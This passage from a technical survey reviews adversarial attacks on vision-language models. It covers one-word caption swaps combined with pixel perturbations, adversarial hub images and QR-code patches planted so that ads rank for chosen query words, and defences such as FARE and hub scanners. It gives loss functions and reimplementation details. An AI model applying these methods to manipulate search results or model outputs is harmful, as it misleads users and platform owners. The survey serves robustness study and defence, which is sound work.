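| a puppy runs on the beach | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1st |
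| a horse runs on the beach | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2nd |
| a man runs on the beach | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 3rd |

The attack chooses "man" because it gives the lowest similarity to the dog picture, 0.24. That picture falls from first place to third, so the attack succeeds at k = 1 and k = 2 by the usual measure. But the top result is now a picture of a man running by the sea, which is exactly what the altered query describes. The main objection to these attacks is that such a result may not be an error.

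### Altering the picture as well

The best-known attacks change one word and also perturb the picture, by at most 2/255. The simplest version runs the two attacks separately, so they can cancel out. Suppose the picture's embedding points at 0° and the caption's at 20°, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.94. The text attack moves the caption to 50°. The image attack only pushes the picture away from its original embedding, so a 40° move in either direction is equally good. At −40°, the picture is 90° from the caption and the similarity is 0, but at +40° it is only 10° away and the similarity is 0.98, higher than before the attack.

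Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack to prevent this. It chooses the new word first and then perturbs the picture to maximise

distance(new picture, old picture) + 3 × distance(new picture, new caption)

The second term rules out the +40° solution. The attack changes the text first because words are discrete and so harder to optimise, and the pixels can then be adjusted to suit the chosen word. This version is for CLIP. For ALBEF and TCL, Co-Attack can apply the same idea to the joint image-text embedding from those models' second stage.

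Co-Attack uses one caption per picture, which causes trouble when the attack has to transfer. With ALBEF as the surrogate, Lu and colleagues found that 80.60% of Co-Attack's pictures no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF itself. On TCL, about half of those pictures (50.50%) matched one of the captions that the attack had not used. Their Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore works with the whole set of captions, usually five:

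1. For every caption of the picture, choose the one-word change that makes it least similar to the picture.
2. Perturb the picture so that its embedding moves away from all the altered captions. Do this for copies of the picture at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original.
3. Return to the original caption and choose its one-word change again, this time against the altered picture.

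With SGA, the share of pictures that matched another caption on TCL fell to 28.91%. The different sizes helped more than the extra captions. In text-to-image search on TCL, going from one size to five raised success from 44.12% to 55.21%, while going from one extra caption to five raised it from 51.14% to 55.21%.

Liu and colleagues object that SGA and a later attack, DRA, lower the similarity of mismatched pairs as well as matching ones. Ranking depends only on the differences between similarities, so if an attack took 0.10 off every number in the first row of the table above, the dog picture would still come first. Their own attack, HQA-VLAttack, lowers a picture's similarity to its own captions and raises its similarity to other pictures' captions. Their published loss adds the two kinds of similarity together, so the attack does this only if the weight on the matching pairs is negative.

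### Two meanings of "success rate"

Published success rates for the same attack can differ by a factor of three. For Co-Attack against CLIP on MSCOCO text-to-image search, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 32.31% at k = 1, while Lu and colleagues report 98.80%.

The two papers appear to measure different things. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines the success rate as the model's result without the attack minus its result under attack, and describes this as similar to the measure for Co-Attack. Suppose a model puts the right picture first for 330 of 1,000 captions, and for only 4 of those under attack. Its recall has fallen by 32.6 percentage points, and the attack has spoiled 98.8% of the correct results (326 of 330).

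Lu and colleagues' figures fit the second measure. This reading implies that CLIP fails on about two thirds of MSCOCO captions without any attack. If so, a rate that included those failures would rarely fall far below 67%, but one weak attack in their results scores 10.70%.

Below, a percentage is the share of originally correct results that the attack made incorrect, and "points" measure the drop in recall. A model with poor recall can lose only a few points, so a small drop may reflect a weak model instead of a weak attack.

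### Results with full access to the model

The table shows how often white-box attacks succeed at k = 1 when a user searches for images with text. The figures come from Lu and colleagues, whose attacks all changed one word, changed pixels by at most 2/255, or did both. CLIP here uses a vision transformer as its image encoder.

| Model and dataset | One word | Picture | Both, separately | Co-Attack | SGA |
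|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 27.46% | 58.65% | 73.95% | 83.86% | 97.28% |
| TCL, Flickr30K | 29.17% | 79.48% | 86.07% | 85.59% | 98.81% |
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 39.08% | 78.61% | 86.79% | 95.86% | 98.94% |
| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 36.13% | 86.30% | 89.88% | 87.83% | 96.95% |
| TCL, MSCOCO | 48.48% | 69.53% | 78.97% | 91.39% | 99.15% |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 51.68% | 66.85% | 77.94% | 98.80% | 99.79% |

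An attacker with access to the gradients does more damage by changing the picture than by changing a word. Changing a word also hurts retrieval, and more so on MSCOCO, whose test set has 5,000 pictures instead of 1,000. A larger collection probably contains more pictures that match the caption almost as well as the correct one, so a smaller drop in similarity is enough to push the correct picture out of first place. A search engine with millions of pictures would be even more sensitive to a changed word, at least at k = 1.

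Changing one word of the caption rarely pushes the right picture far down the list of results. On CLIP with Flickr30K, the attack's success rate falls from 39.08% at k = 1 to 24.08% at k = 5 and 17.44% at k = 10. Someone who looks through a page of results would usually still find the picture.

Attacks succeed less often in the other direction, when the user searches for captions with a picture. Changing a word in the captions spoiled 28.34% of CLIP's results on Flickr30K at k = 1 and 6.81% at k = 10. For ALBEF, the rates were 11.57% and 1.10%. Changing one word per caption rarely pushes all five correct captions out of the results.

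The effect of changing a word also depends on which embedding the attack targets. Models like ALBEF output a summary vector for the sentence as well as a vector for every token. Zhang and colleagues found that a word chosen to move the summary vector cut ALBEF's recall on Flickr30K by 21.42 points, compared with 16.02 for a word chosen to move all the vectors. Attacks on the image showed the opposite pattern, cutting recall by 48.88 points when they targeted the summary vector and 56.54 when they targeted all the vectors. A tester who attacks both inputs may therefore need a different target for each.

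### What the word contributes when the attack transfers

How much the word change and the picture change each contribute to an attack is different when the attacker has to use a surrogate. Lu and colleagues also ran SGA on each input alone, so the two contributions can be separated. All the attacks in this table use ALBEF as the surrogate, and the rates are for text-to-image search on Flickr30K at k = 1.

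| Victim | Word only | Picture only | Both | Added by the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF itself | 26.17% | 90.08% | 97.28% | 7.20 |
| TCL | 26.43% | 28.00% | 55.25% | 27.25 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 36.82% | 16.72% | 44.16% | 27.44 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 37.77% | 17.77% | 46.57% | 28.80 |

On the surrogate, changing the word adds little because changing the picture is already so effective alone. On the other three models, the word change adds 27 to 29 percentage points. It accounts for most of the joint attack's success on the two CLIP models, where the effect of changing the picture falls from 90% to below 20%, while changing the word is more effective than on ALBEF.

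BERT-Attack, which changes only the caption, does almost as well on CLIP as the full SGA attack. With ALBEF as the surrogate, it spoiled 43.17% of results on the vision-transformer version of CLIP, compared with 44.16% for SGA. Co-Attack spoiled only 36.48%, although it changes the picture as well as the caption. Co-Attack's choice of words is probably the reason, since its word change alone spoiled 31.73%.

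Substitute words chosen using another model can work better than words chosen using the attacked model itself. BERT-Attack spoiled 39.08% of CLIP's results on Flickr30K when it used CLIP's own text encoder, 43.17% with ALBEF's and 44.49% with TCL's. Pixel perturbations, by contrast, work better on the model they were computed on. A change that works equally well whichever model was used to choose it probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one encoder. The simplest explanation is that many of these substitutes change the caption's meaning, which affects every model.

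The same pattern appears on a more recent model with a much larger pixel cap. Wang and colleagues used CLIP as the surrogate and allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, eight times the usual cap. On BLIP-2 with MSCOCO, BERT-Attack alone cut text-to-image recall by 18.8 points, while the best image-only attack cut it by 9.4. Attacking both the image and the caption cut it by 20.2 points with SGA and 20.9 with VLP-attack, the researchers' own method. VLP-attack therefore lowered recall by about two points more than changing the word alone.

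However, ten optimisation steps may be too few to show VLP-attack's full effect. On BLIP-2 with Flickr30K, raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 increased the effect from 20.5 to 31.9 points, while the share of altered tokens hardly changed. VLP-attack also isn't strictly limited to one word, and it changed 14.6% of the tokens in Flickr30K captions, compared with 10.8% for the methods that are.

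The altered pictures alone do have some effect on image captioning. When Lu and colleagues gave BLIP the pictures SGA had computed on ALBEF, the CIDEr score of BLIP's captions fell from 133.3 to 116.0.

### Synonyms do much less damage

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*, compared three sources of substitutes within the same joint attack, which they call CMI-Attack:

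- WordNet, a dictionary database, supplies synonyms.
- A masked language model supplies words that fit the gap, as in BERT-Attack.
- GloVe, a set of word embeddings, supplies words with similar vectors.

The limits were still one word and 2/255, and the surrogate was again ALBEF on Flickr30K. The rates are for text-to-image search at k = 1. The last row shows SGA's attack on the image alone, for comparison.

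| Substitute | TCL | CLIP, vision transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonym | 36.98% | 18.81% | 19.28% |
| Masked language model | 59.52% | 48.49% | 50.74% |
| GloVe neighbour | 69.40% | 53.70% | 54.34% |
| None (SGA, picture only) | 28.00% | 16.72% | 17.77% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that substitutes from embeddings transfer better than those from words. But the order of the rows also fits a simpler explanation, that the attack works better when the substitutes are less likely to preserve the caption's meaning. GloVe vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Dog" and "cat" occur in similar contexts, as do "man" and "woman", so each is a near neighbour of the other, even though swapping them makes a correct caption false.

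With real synonyms, the joint attack did only one to two percentage points better on CLIP than SGA's change to the image alone. The synonyms probably contributed even less than that, because Fu and colleagues' version of the image attack is probably stronger than SGA's. On TCL, the joint attack did nine points better.

WordNet's rates may also be low because it offers few or no synonyms for many words, so the attack may have had few candidates to choose from or left some captions unchanged. A tester could check this by giving each source the same number of candidates and leaving out captions for which any source has none.

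The question also matters for interpreting CMI-Attack's overall result on TCL, which is 69.64%, well above SGA's 55.25%. The attack switches to GloVe for substitute words, with a masked model as a fallback for words that GloVe lacks, and it carries the picture's gradients over from the text stage to the image stage. Fu and colleagues tested each change separately and averaged success over both directions of search. On TCL, the new substitutes alone raised the average from 51.38% to 62.19%, while sharing gradients alone raised it to 54.10%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving the attacker a freer choice of words.

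### When a different result is correct

If "cat" replaces "dog" in a query, a search engine that returns a cat has done its job. An attack on the text is only an attack if the new caption still describes the original picture. The studies differ in how they try to ensure this:

| Study | Source of substitutes | Evidence that meaning survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | masked language model | none beyond the choice of BERT-Attack |
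| Lu and colleagues | masked language model | none beyond the choice of BERT-Attack |
| Fu and colleagues | GloVe, with a similarity threshold | printed examples |
| Wang and colleagues | optimised word probabilities | a penalty during the attack and a sentence-similarity score |
| Liu and colleagues | counter-fitted word vectors, with a similarity threshold | the design of the vectors |

A masked language model predicts a word only from its context, and opposites often fit the same context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a blank between "I" and "you", which the model may fill with "love" or "hate". They instead use counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers made by adjusting ordinary word vectors so that synonyms move together and opposites move apart. In the beach example, substitutes chosen with these vectors would probably include "puppy" but not "horse" or "man", and the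 dog picture would stay in first place. Liu and colleagues still use the masked model for any word without a counter-fitted vector, so opposites remain possible for those words.

Wang and colleagues are the only ones of the five to measure how close in meaning the altered captions are to the originals, using a sentence encoder. On Flickr30K, the average similarity was 90.7 for BERT-Attack, 90.4 for SGA and 90.3 for VLP-attack, which they take as a sign that the altered captions keep their meaning. These scores are hard to interpret without a reference point. "A man runs on the beach" shares five of its six words with the original caption and may well score high. If captions with a deliberately wrong noun also averaged about 90, the score could not be used to tell a harmless substitute from a false one.

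VLP-attack also penalizes changes of meaning, but this barely weakens the attack. Removing the penalty lowered the average similarity from 90.3 to 88.6, while the attack's effect on ALBEF rose only from 35.2 to 36.0 points in image-to-text search and stayed at 38.9 in text-to-image search. Either the attack doesn't need to change the meaning, or the penalty is too weak to stop it from doing so.

People could check this by judging whether the altered caption is still true of the original picture. Suppose an attack spoils 39 of 100 correct results, and people find that 25 of the 39 new captions no longer fit their pictures. Then only 14 are errors by the model. The same people should also judge the unaltered captions, since some captions in any dataset are already wrong.

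The objection is weak against the white-box results for pictures. A person sees the same scene after a pixel change of 2/255, yet that change alone spoiled between 58% and 87% of results on the three models in the first results table. The objection is much stronger against transfer to CLIP, where changing the word accounts for most of the attack's success and synonyms had little effect. A claim that a joint attack transfers to an unseen retrieval model should therefore include the success rates for the picture alone and with checked synonyms.

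### When the ranking should change but doesn't

A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a word that makes the caption false. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar et al., 2017) replaced one noun in each MSCOCO caption it used with a related but wrong one, such as another animal. Models of the time often failed to detect that the caption no longer fitted the picture, while people found the task easy.

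Such a model would look robust in the studies above. If the query changes from "dog" to "man" and the dog picture stays first, the attack has failed and the model gets credit. Whether it deserves the credit depends on the substitute:

| Substitute | Original picture stays first | Another picture comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | correct | error caused by the attack |
| Changes the meaning | possible FOIL error | usually correct |

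The bottom row calls the error only "possible" because a small collection may not contain a better match. If none of the 1,000 pictures in Flickr30K's test set shows a man running on a beach, a dog running on a beach is a reasonable first result. FOIL avoids this problem by testing one picture and one caption at a time.

Visual entailment is a closer modern equivalent. The model receives a picture and a sentence and decides whether the picture supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Zhang and colleagues took pairs in which the picture supported the sentence and replaced one token. The success rate ranged from 20.74% to 34.36% on ALBEF and from 27.20% to 37.23% on TCL, depending on which embedding they attacked. These models clearly react to single words, but the rates don't show how often they were right to react.

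Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with words chosen using CLIP. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on ALBEF, 12.1 on TCL, 7.2 on BLIP-2 and 2.3 on MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 was the most robust of the four if the substitutes were synonyms, but if many of them made the sentence false, it may have missed the wrong word most often. Its accuracy may also have fallen least because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

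A tester can separate these explanations by swapping words in the same captions using two lists, one of confirmed synonyms and one of words confirmed to change the caption's meaning. A good model keeps its answer for the first list and changes it for the second. In retrieval, testing the second list requires a collection with a picture that matches each altered caption, so that a correct result exists.

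## Making a planted item rank for a chosen query word

An attacker can leave the query alone and plant a picture in the searched collection that ranks highly whenever a query contains a chosen word. For example, an advertisement for shoes might come up for any query containing "cow". This is the retrieval counterpart of the keyword attack on captions, because both must work for one chosen word, regardless of the words around it. The attacker must be able to add pictures to the collection, as advertisers, sellers and social media users often can. The strongest attacks also need white-box access to the retrieval model.

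*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes a forerunner, a single unrecognisable image that is likely to be the top result for many search terms. It lists product placement and censorship among the possible uses. *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) promotes one video for several chosen queries at once.

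### One picture for many sentences

The attacker doesn't know the exact queries in advance. "A brown cow in a field" and "the dog is running around the cow" describe different scenes, and the planted picture should rank for both. The attacker therefore collects sample sentences that contain the word and looks for the picture with the highest mean similarity to them. If every embedding has a length of 1, this mean is

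mean similarity = ‖c‖ × cos(picture, c)

where c is the centroid, the average of the sentence embeddings, and ‖c‖ is its length. The picture has no effect on ‖c‖, so the attacker only has to move the picture's embedding towards the centroid. The length ‖c‖ is also the highest mean similarity that any picture can reach, and it is lower when the sentences have less in common.

Suppose the embedding of every "cow" sentence is the sum of a shared part of length 0.6 and a unique part of length 0.8, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. A picture whose embedding matches one sentence perfectly has a similarity of 1 with that sentence, but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each of the others. A picture whose embedding points in the shared direction has a similarity of 0.6 with all of them. If the correct picture for each sentence has a similarity of 0.5, the first picture outranks it for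 only one sentence, while the second does so for every "cow" sentence.

Averaging the sentences' embeddings is a way to find the direction they share. Over 100 sentences, the parts that differ average out to a length of only 0.08, while the shared part stays at 0.6. But the attack fails for a sentence whose embedding depends little on the word. If "cow" contributes only 0.3 to the embedding of "white child with a helmet on and cow vest", the planted picture scores about 0.3 and ranks below other pictures.

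*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) supports the use of an average. The planted picture came first for 85.1% of test captions when it was aimed at the centroid of 100 sample captions, and for 11.8% when it was aimed at the single most central caption in the sample.

### The Trojan-horse attack

Hu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, hide the perturbation in a QR code, which people expect to see in an advertisement. For each query word, the attack has three steps:

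1. Collect up to 500 training captions that contain the word and average their embeddings.
2. Paste the same QR code into the top right corner of 20 advertising pictures from the internet.
3. Adjust the pixels of the code over 300 iterations, so that the embeddings of all 20 pictures move towards the average.

The loss is

mean over the 20 pictures of [1 − cos(picture, average)] + λ × ‖patch − original code‖²

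The second term keeps the code close enough to the original for a phone to scan, and λ is 0.3. The published update rule adds the gradient of this loss at each step, but a reimplementation should subtract it.

Hu and colleagues tested 24 words from Flickr30k captions, eight each of nouns (such as "cow" and "waiter"), verbs (such as "floating") and adjectives (such as "navy"). The retrieval models were the original CLIP and two copies of it, one fine-tuned on Flickr30k and one on MSCOCO. An attack succeeded if at least one of the 20 planted pictures was among the first ten results.

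| Collection and model | Unaltered advertisements | Sample captions from the same dataset | Sample captions from the other dataset | Patch computed on original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, original CLIP | 0.0% | 97.2% | 83.1% | – |
| Flickr30k, fine-tuned CLIP | 0.8% | 77.1% | 58.6% | 18.5% |
| MSCOCO, original CLIP | 0.0% | 82.3% | 77.8% | – |
| MSCOCO, fine-tuned CLIP | 1.8% | 44.9% | 44.5% | 7.8% |

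The unaltered advertisements almost never appear, so the patch causes nearly all of the effect. But the rates are for a set of 20 pictures, and a single planted picture would succeed less often.

On the original CLIP, the planted pictures also displaced correct ones. The share of Flickr30k queries with a correct picture in the top ten fell from 94.9% to 52.1%, which requires several planted pictures near the top. On the fine-tuned copy, the share fell only from 98.6% to 95.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that a better model ranks more relevant pictures at the top, leaving less room for planted ones. Fine-tuning may also have moved sentences with the same word further apart, which would lower the ceiling ‖c‖. A tester can check this by computing ‖c‖ for each word on both models.

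The last column of the table shows how often the attack succeeded on a model other than the one attacked. The fine-tuned copies have the same architecture as the original CLIP and started from its weights, yet the success rate fell from 77.1% to 18.5% on Flickr30k and from 44.9% to 7.8% on MSCOCO.

Hu and colleagues say that only queries with the chosen word activate the pictures, but they don't report how often the pictures appear for other queries. They also report only averages across words, though the results may differ widely between a word like "cow", which names something a picture can show, and one like "front", which appears in captions of all kinds of scenes.

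### Hubs for all queries and for one concept

A hub is an item whose embedding is unusually close to many others, so it comes up for unrelated queries. Hubs occur naturally in spaces with many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues make them deliberately by adding a perturbation of at most 16/255 to an ordinary picture. They distinguish universal hubs, which are meant to rank high for every query, from concept-specific hubs, which are meant to rank high only for queries about one subject.

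Their main test searches 5,000 MSCOCO pictures, using the pictures' 25,000 captions as queries. Each universal hub is a single picture altered so that its embedding is close to the centroid of the embeddings of 100 random captions. On ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures, text and sound in one space, one hub was the top result for more than 21,000 of the captions. The strongest natural hub, an unaltered picture, came first for 102. At least 99.6% of the queries were captions that the attacker had not used to make the hub.

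The hub outranks the correct pictures because ordinary matches are weak. In ImageBind, the average similarity between a picture and its own caption is only 0.311, while the average similarity between a caption and the centroid of all captions is 0.454. The attacked picture reached an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct picture was, without resembling any particular scene.

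A user would notice one wrong picture at the top of otherwise normal results. The share of queries with the correct picture in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with it in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

Zhang and colleagues define the concept for a concept-specific hub in two ways. A word hub targets all captions that contain a given word, taken from a list of 100 visual words that ChatGPT picked from the captions. A cluster hub targets one of 1,000 groups of captions with similar embeddings, which may describe related scenes in different words. The table shows how often each type of hub appeared in the results on ImageBind.

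| Hub | Target queries, k = 1 | Target queries, k = 10 | Other queries, k = 1 | Other queries, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 99.0% | – | – |
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The word hub best matches the goal of ranking for a chosen word, but it is the weakest of the three on its target queries. Sentences that share a word can differ much more in meaning than those in a cluster, which are grouped by similarity. However, the word hub is by far the most selective. A typical cluster hub comes first for 8.6% of the captions outside its cluster, or about 2,150, while the cluster itself contains only 25 captions on average.

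Success also varies a lot between words. The word hubs ranked in the top ten for 61.7% of target queries, yet Zhang and colleagues report a median rank of 50.8. The median over all queries would be at most 10, so they must have averaged the medians of the separate words, and the hub must have ranked very low for some words. Testers should therefore report results for each word separately.

### How far the effect spreads across queries

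Zhang and colleagues built the word and cluster hubs in the table from the same captions they used as test queries. In a further test, they built hubs from sentences in other datasets and kept the MSCOCO captions as queries. The rates are the share of queries for which a hub ranked first.

| Source of the sample sentences | Universal hub | Word hub | Cluster hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
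| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

How well a universal hub works depends heavily on how closely the sample resembles the real queries. Captions of everyday videos are a reasonable substitute for captions of everyday photos, but descriptions of birds are not. The concept-specific hubs did better with every source, because a sentence about a dog helps a hub rank for other sentences about dogs wherever it comes from.

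Word hubs built from video captions reached 67.1%, while those built from the target captions reached only 28.6%. This is surprising because the target captions are the queries the attacker wants to reach. The difference probably arose because the two tests used different words. ChatGPT chose the words for one test, while Zhang and colleagues used words that occurred in both datasets for the other. The standard deviation with video captions was 30 percentage points, so the choice of words could easily account for the gap.

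The 91.1% for cluster hubs also slightly overstates how well an attacker would do. Zhang and colleagues clustered both datasets together, so the real queries influenced which sample sentences were grouped under a concept. An attacker without those queries would have to guess which sentences belonged together.

The Trojan-horse results follow the same pattern. They fell by 0.4 to 18.5 percentage points, depending on the model and collection, when the sample captions came from the other dataset, and by 37.1 and 58.6 points when a fine-tuned copy replaced the attacked model.

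### How far it spreads across models

Zhang and colleagues also tried to place universal hubs in systems whose model they treated as unknown. In one test, they computed the hub on three models together and used it against a fourth. In another, they used no surrogate model. Instead, they sent up to 100,000 queries to the victim's embedding model and kept the changes to the picture that brought it closer to the centroid. The table gives the share of MSCOCO captions for which the hub was among the first ten results.

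| Victim | Full access | Three surrogates | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 99.0% | 98.2% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 98.9% | 98.1% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 87.5% | 1.1% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 23.4% |

The two high transfer rates are between closely related models, so they are not evidence that the attack works on unfamiliar ones. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of the OpenCLIP vision transformer, and each was among the surrogates for the other. They also perform almost identically without a hub in the collection, ranking the correct picture first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions. The hub almost never appeared for the two victims without such a close relative.

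Concept-specific word hubs computed on ImageBind ranked first for 26.1% of their target queries on OpenCLIP, close to the 28.6% on ImageBind itself, but transfer between other pairs of models was much weaker. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), which plants a picture in a collection of document images, reports zero retrieval success on models other than the one attacked.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on similar architecture. The Trojan-horse results suggest that similar architecture isn't enough, since the fine-tuned copies of CLIP had the same architecture as the surrogate. Sharing the same weights may matter more. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues used one surrogate and a small patch, while Zhang and colleagues used three surrogates and changed the whole image.

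The effect therefore transfers much more easily across queries than across models. An attacker can use a sample of about 100 similar sentences in place of the real queries, but can't easily substitute a different encoder for the real one. As with attacks on vision-language models, a tester should check which encoder the system uses and whether its owner has fine-tuned it.

An attacker without a suitable surrogate has an easier task if the picture can look like anything. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start from a white canvas, change one random colour value at a time, and keep each change that raises the similarity to a chosen sentence. After 50,000 attempts per target on OpenCLIP, the canvases had an average similarity of 0.331 with sentences such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", compared with 0.267 for real pictures. The canvases still looked blank except for a few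 coloured dots.

Gupta and colleagues ranked sentences for each canvas rather than pictures for each sentence. But a canvas that scores higher than real photos of a spaniel would probably rank above them in a search. Each canvas had a single target, so the result is weak evidence on whether one canvas could rank for many queries that share a word. The hubs in the 100,000-query test did much worse, possibly because they had to match thousands of captions while staying within 16/255 of an ordinary picture.

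### Planting text instead of a picture

The planted item can also be a text in a collection that people search with pictures. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this with 20 query pictures and a pool of 25,000 MSCOCO captions. Two optimised tokens gave a planted text 40% Recall@5, and five tokens gave it complete recall. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026), Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai found one text that scores at least as high as human-written captions for many pictures in MSCOCO and Flickr30k.

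### The defences tried against hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, a method designed for natural hubs. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and records which items rank high for them. When one of those items comes first for a new query, the system lowers the item's score according to its similarity to the queries in the bank.

This stopped universal hubs from ever ranking first and cut their presence in the top ten from 99.0% to 12.2%. It did little against concept-specific hubs. Word hubs still ranked first for 22.9% of their target queries, down from 28.6%, and cluster hubs for 95.3%. If only two of 1,000 queries in the bank mention a cow, a "cow" hub looks like an ordinary item for the other 998.

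The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to redo the calculations whenever someone adds a picture. If it redoes them only occasionally, a new hub can rank until the next update. With a faster variant, universal hubs ranked first for only 3.3% of queries, but they were still in the top ten for 45.2%.

Processing the pictures, for example with JPEG compression or blurring, lowered the rate of correct first results by an average of 14.1% across the models, even without an attack. When an attacker applied the same kinds of processing while computing the hub, the hub still ranked first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind.

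Another approach is to search the collection for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and flags items that come up too often, especially for unrelated topics. On MSCOCO, nine of the ten planted universal hubs were among the scanner's ten most suspicious items, and all ten were among its top 20.

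Hubs for a single topic were harder to find. When Habler and colleagues mixed ten of them with 15 harmless universal hubs, the universal hubs used up all the alerts and the scan found none of the ten. A scan limited to queries on the right topic found all ten. A defender against the word attack would have to repeat the scan for every word worth protecting. Habler and colleagues also optimised the planted hubs directly as embeddings, rather than producing them from pictures. Hubs made from real pictures may be less extreme and harder to detect, and an attacker who knows about the scanner could keep them below its threshold.

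## Defences and how to test them

A defender can train the model to respond less to small perturbations, or process each input before the model receives it. Most tests of these defences measure overall damage to captions or how often an attack forces a whole sentence. They don't measure how often an attacker could still swap one noun.

### Training the image encoder to resist perturbations

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models, both use CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, protect such models by adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the encoder further on attacked pictures. Their method, FARE, uses this loss for a picture x:

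loss(x) = maximum over z of ‖new features of z − original features of x‖₂²

Here z is any version of the picture whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original values. Ten steps of projected gradient descent find a version with a large loss, and the training then adjusts the encoder to reduce that loss. FARE needs no labels or captions, and its two passes over ImageNet take about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

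The maximum also covers the unaltered picture x, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and original features of x. A low loss therefore keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to the original ones, so LLaVA's language model, which takes these features as input, can use the new encoder without retraining.

TeCoA, an earlier method, instead trains the encoder to match attacked pictures to their ImageNet class labels. Its loss depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so training can change the vector's length. Vision-language models also use the length, which is one reason their captions get worse with a TeCoA encoder.

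The table compares encoders in LLaVA 1.5. The number in each name is the training cap in 255ths. The first three result columns give CIDEr scores on MSCOCO under attacks meant only to spoil the caption. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for questions about whether an object is in an unaltered picture.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Chosen string forced, 4/255 | Object questions, clean |
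|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 100% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 0% | 72.2 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 2.0% | 80.8 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 0% | 76.3 |

For the targeted test, Schlarmann and colleagues tried six strings on 25 pictures each and ran every attack for 10,000 steps. An attempt succeeded if the output contained the exact string. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a short test would have made even the undefended model look partly safe. No successes in 150 attempts is strong evidence of robustness against these targets, although the true success rate could still be about 2%.

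The result is much weaker evidence about single-word changes, because the targets were strings unrelated to the pictures, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." Changing "horse" to "dog" probably takes a much smaller change in the features.

In one of the printed examples, the attacker wanted LLaVA to insult the user in response to a picture of horses in the snow. With TeCoA-4, the caption changed from "A black horse is standing in the snow" to "A black dog is standing in the snow". This attack failed by the study's criterion, even though it replaced a noun. With FARE-4, the caption still contained "horse".

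Under untargeted attack at 4/255, FARE-4's CIDEr score fell from 102.4 to 40.9, so the attack still changed many captions. This also suggests that single words remain vulnerable, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could choose which word changed.

FARE-4 also lowered CIDEr on clean pictures, by 11% on MSCOCO and by 21% on Flickr30K (from 77.5 to 61.6). The lower score on object questions matters even more here, because getting wrong which objects are present is the kind of mistake a one-word attack tries to cause.

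A defender who only expects transferred perturbations could give up less performance on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to attack OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, then tested them on LLaVA. LLaVA's score fell to 25.5 with the same encoder but was 115.9 with FARE-2. However, an attacker can compute a new perturbation against FARE-2 because its weights are public.

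### Stronger attacks and newer encoders

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested FARE with larger perturbations and a stronger attack. They retrained FARE-4 for images of 336 by 336 pixels. Their ensemble attack uses several reference captions for each image, then runs again on the most resistant images with higher numerical precision. The table gives CIDEr scores on MSCOCO.

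| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE-4 | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

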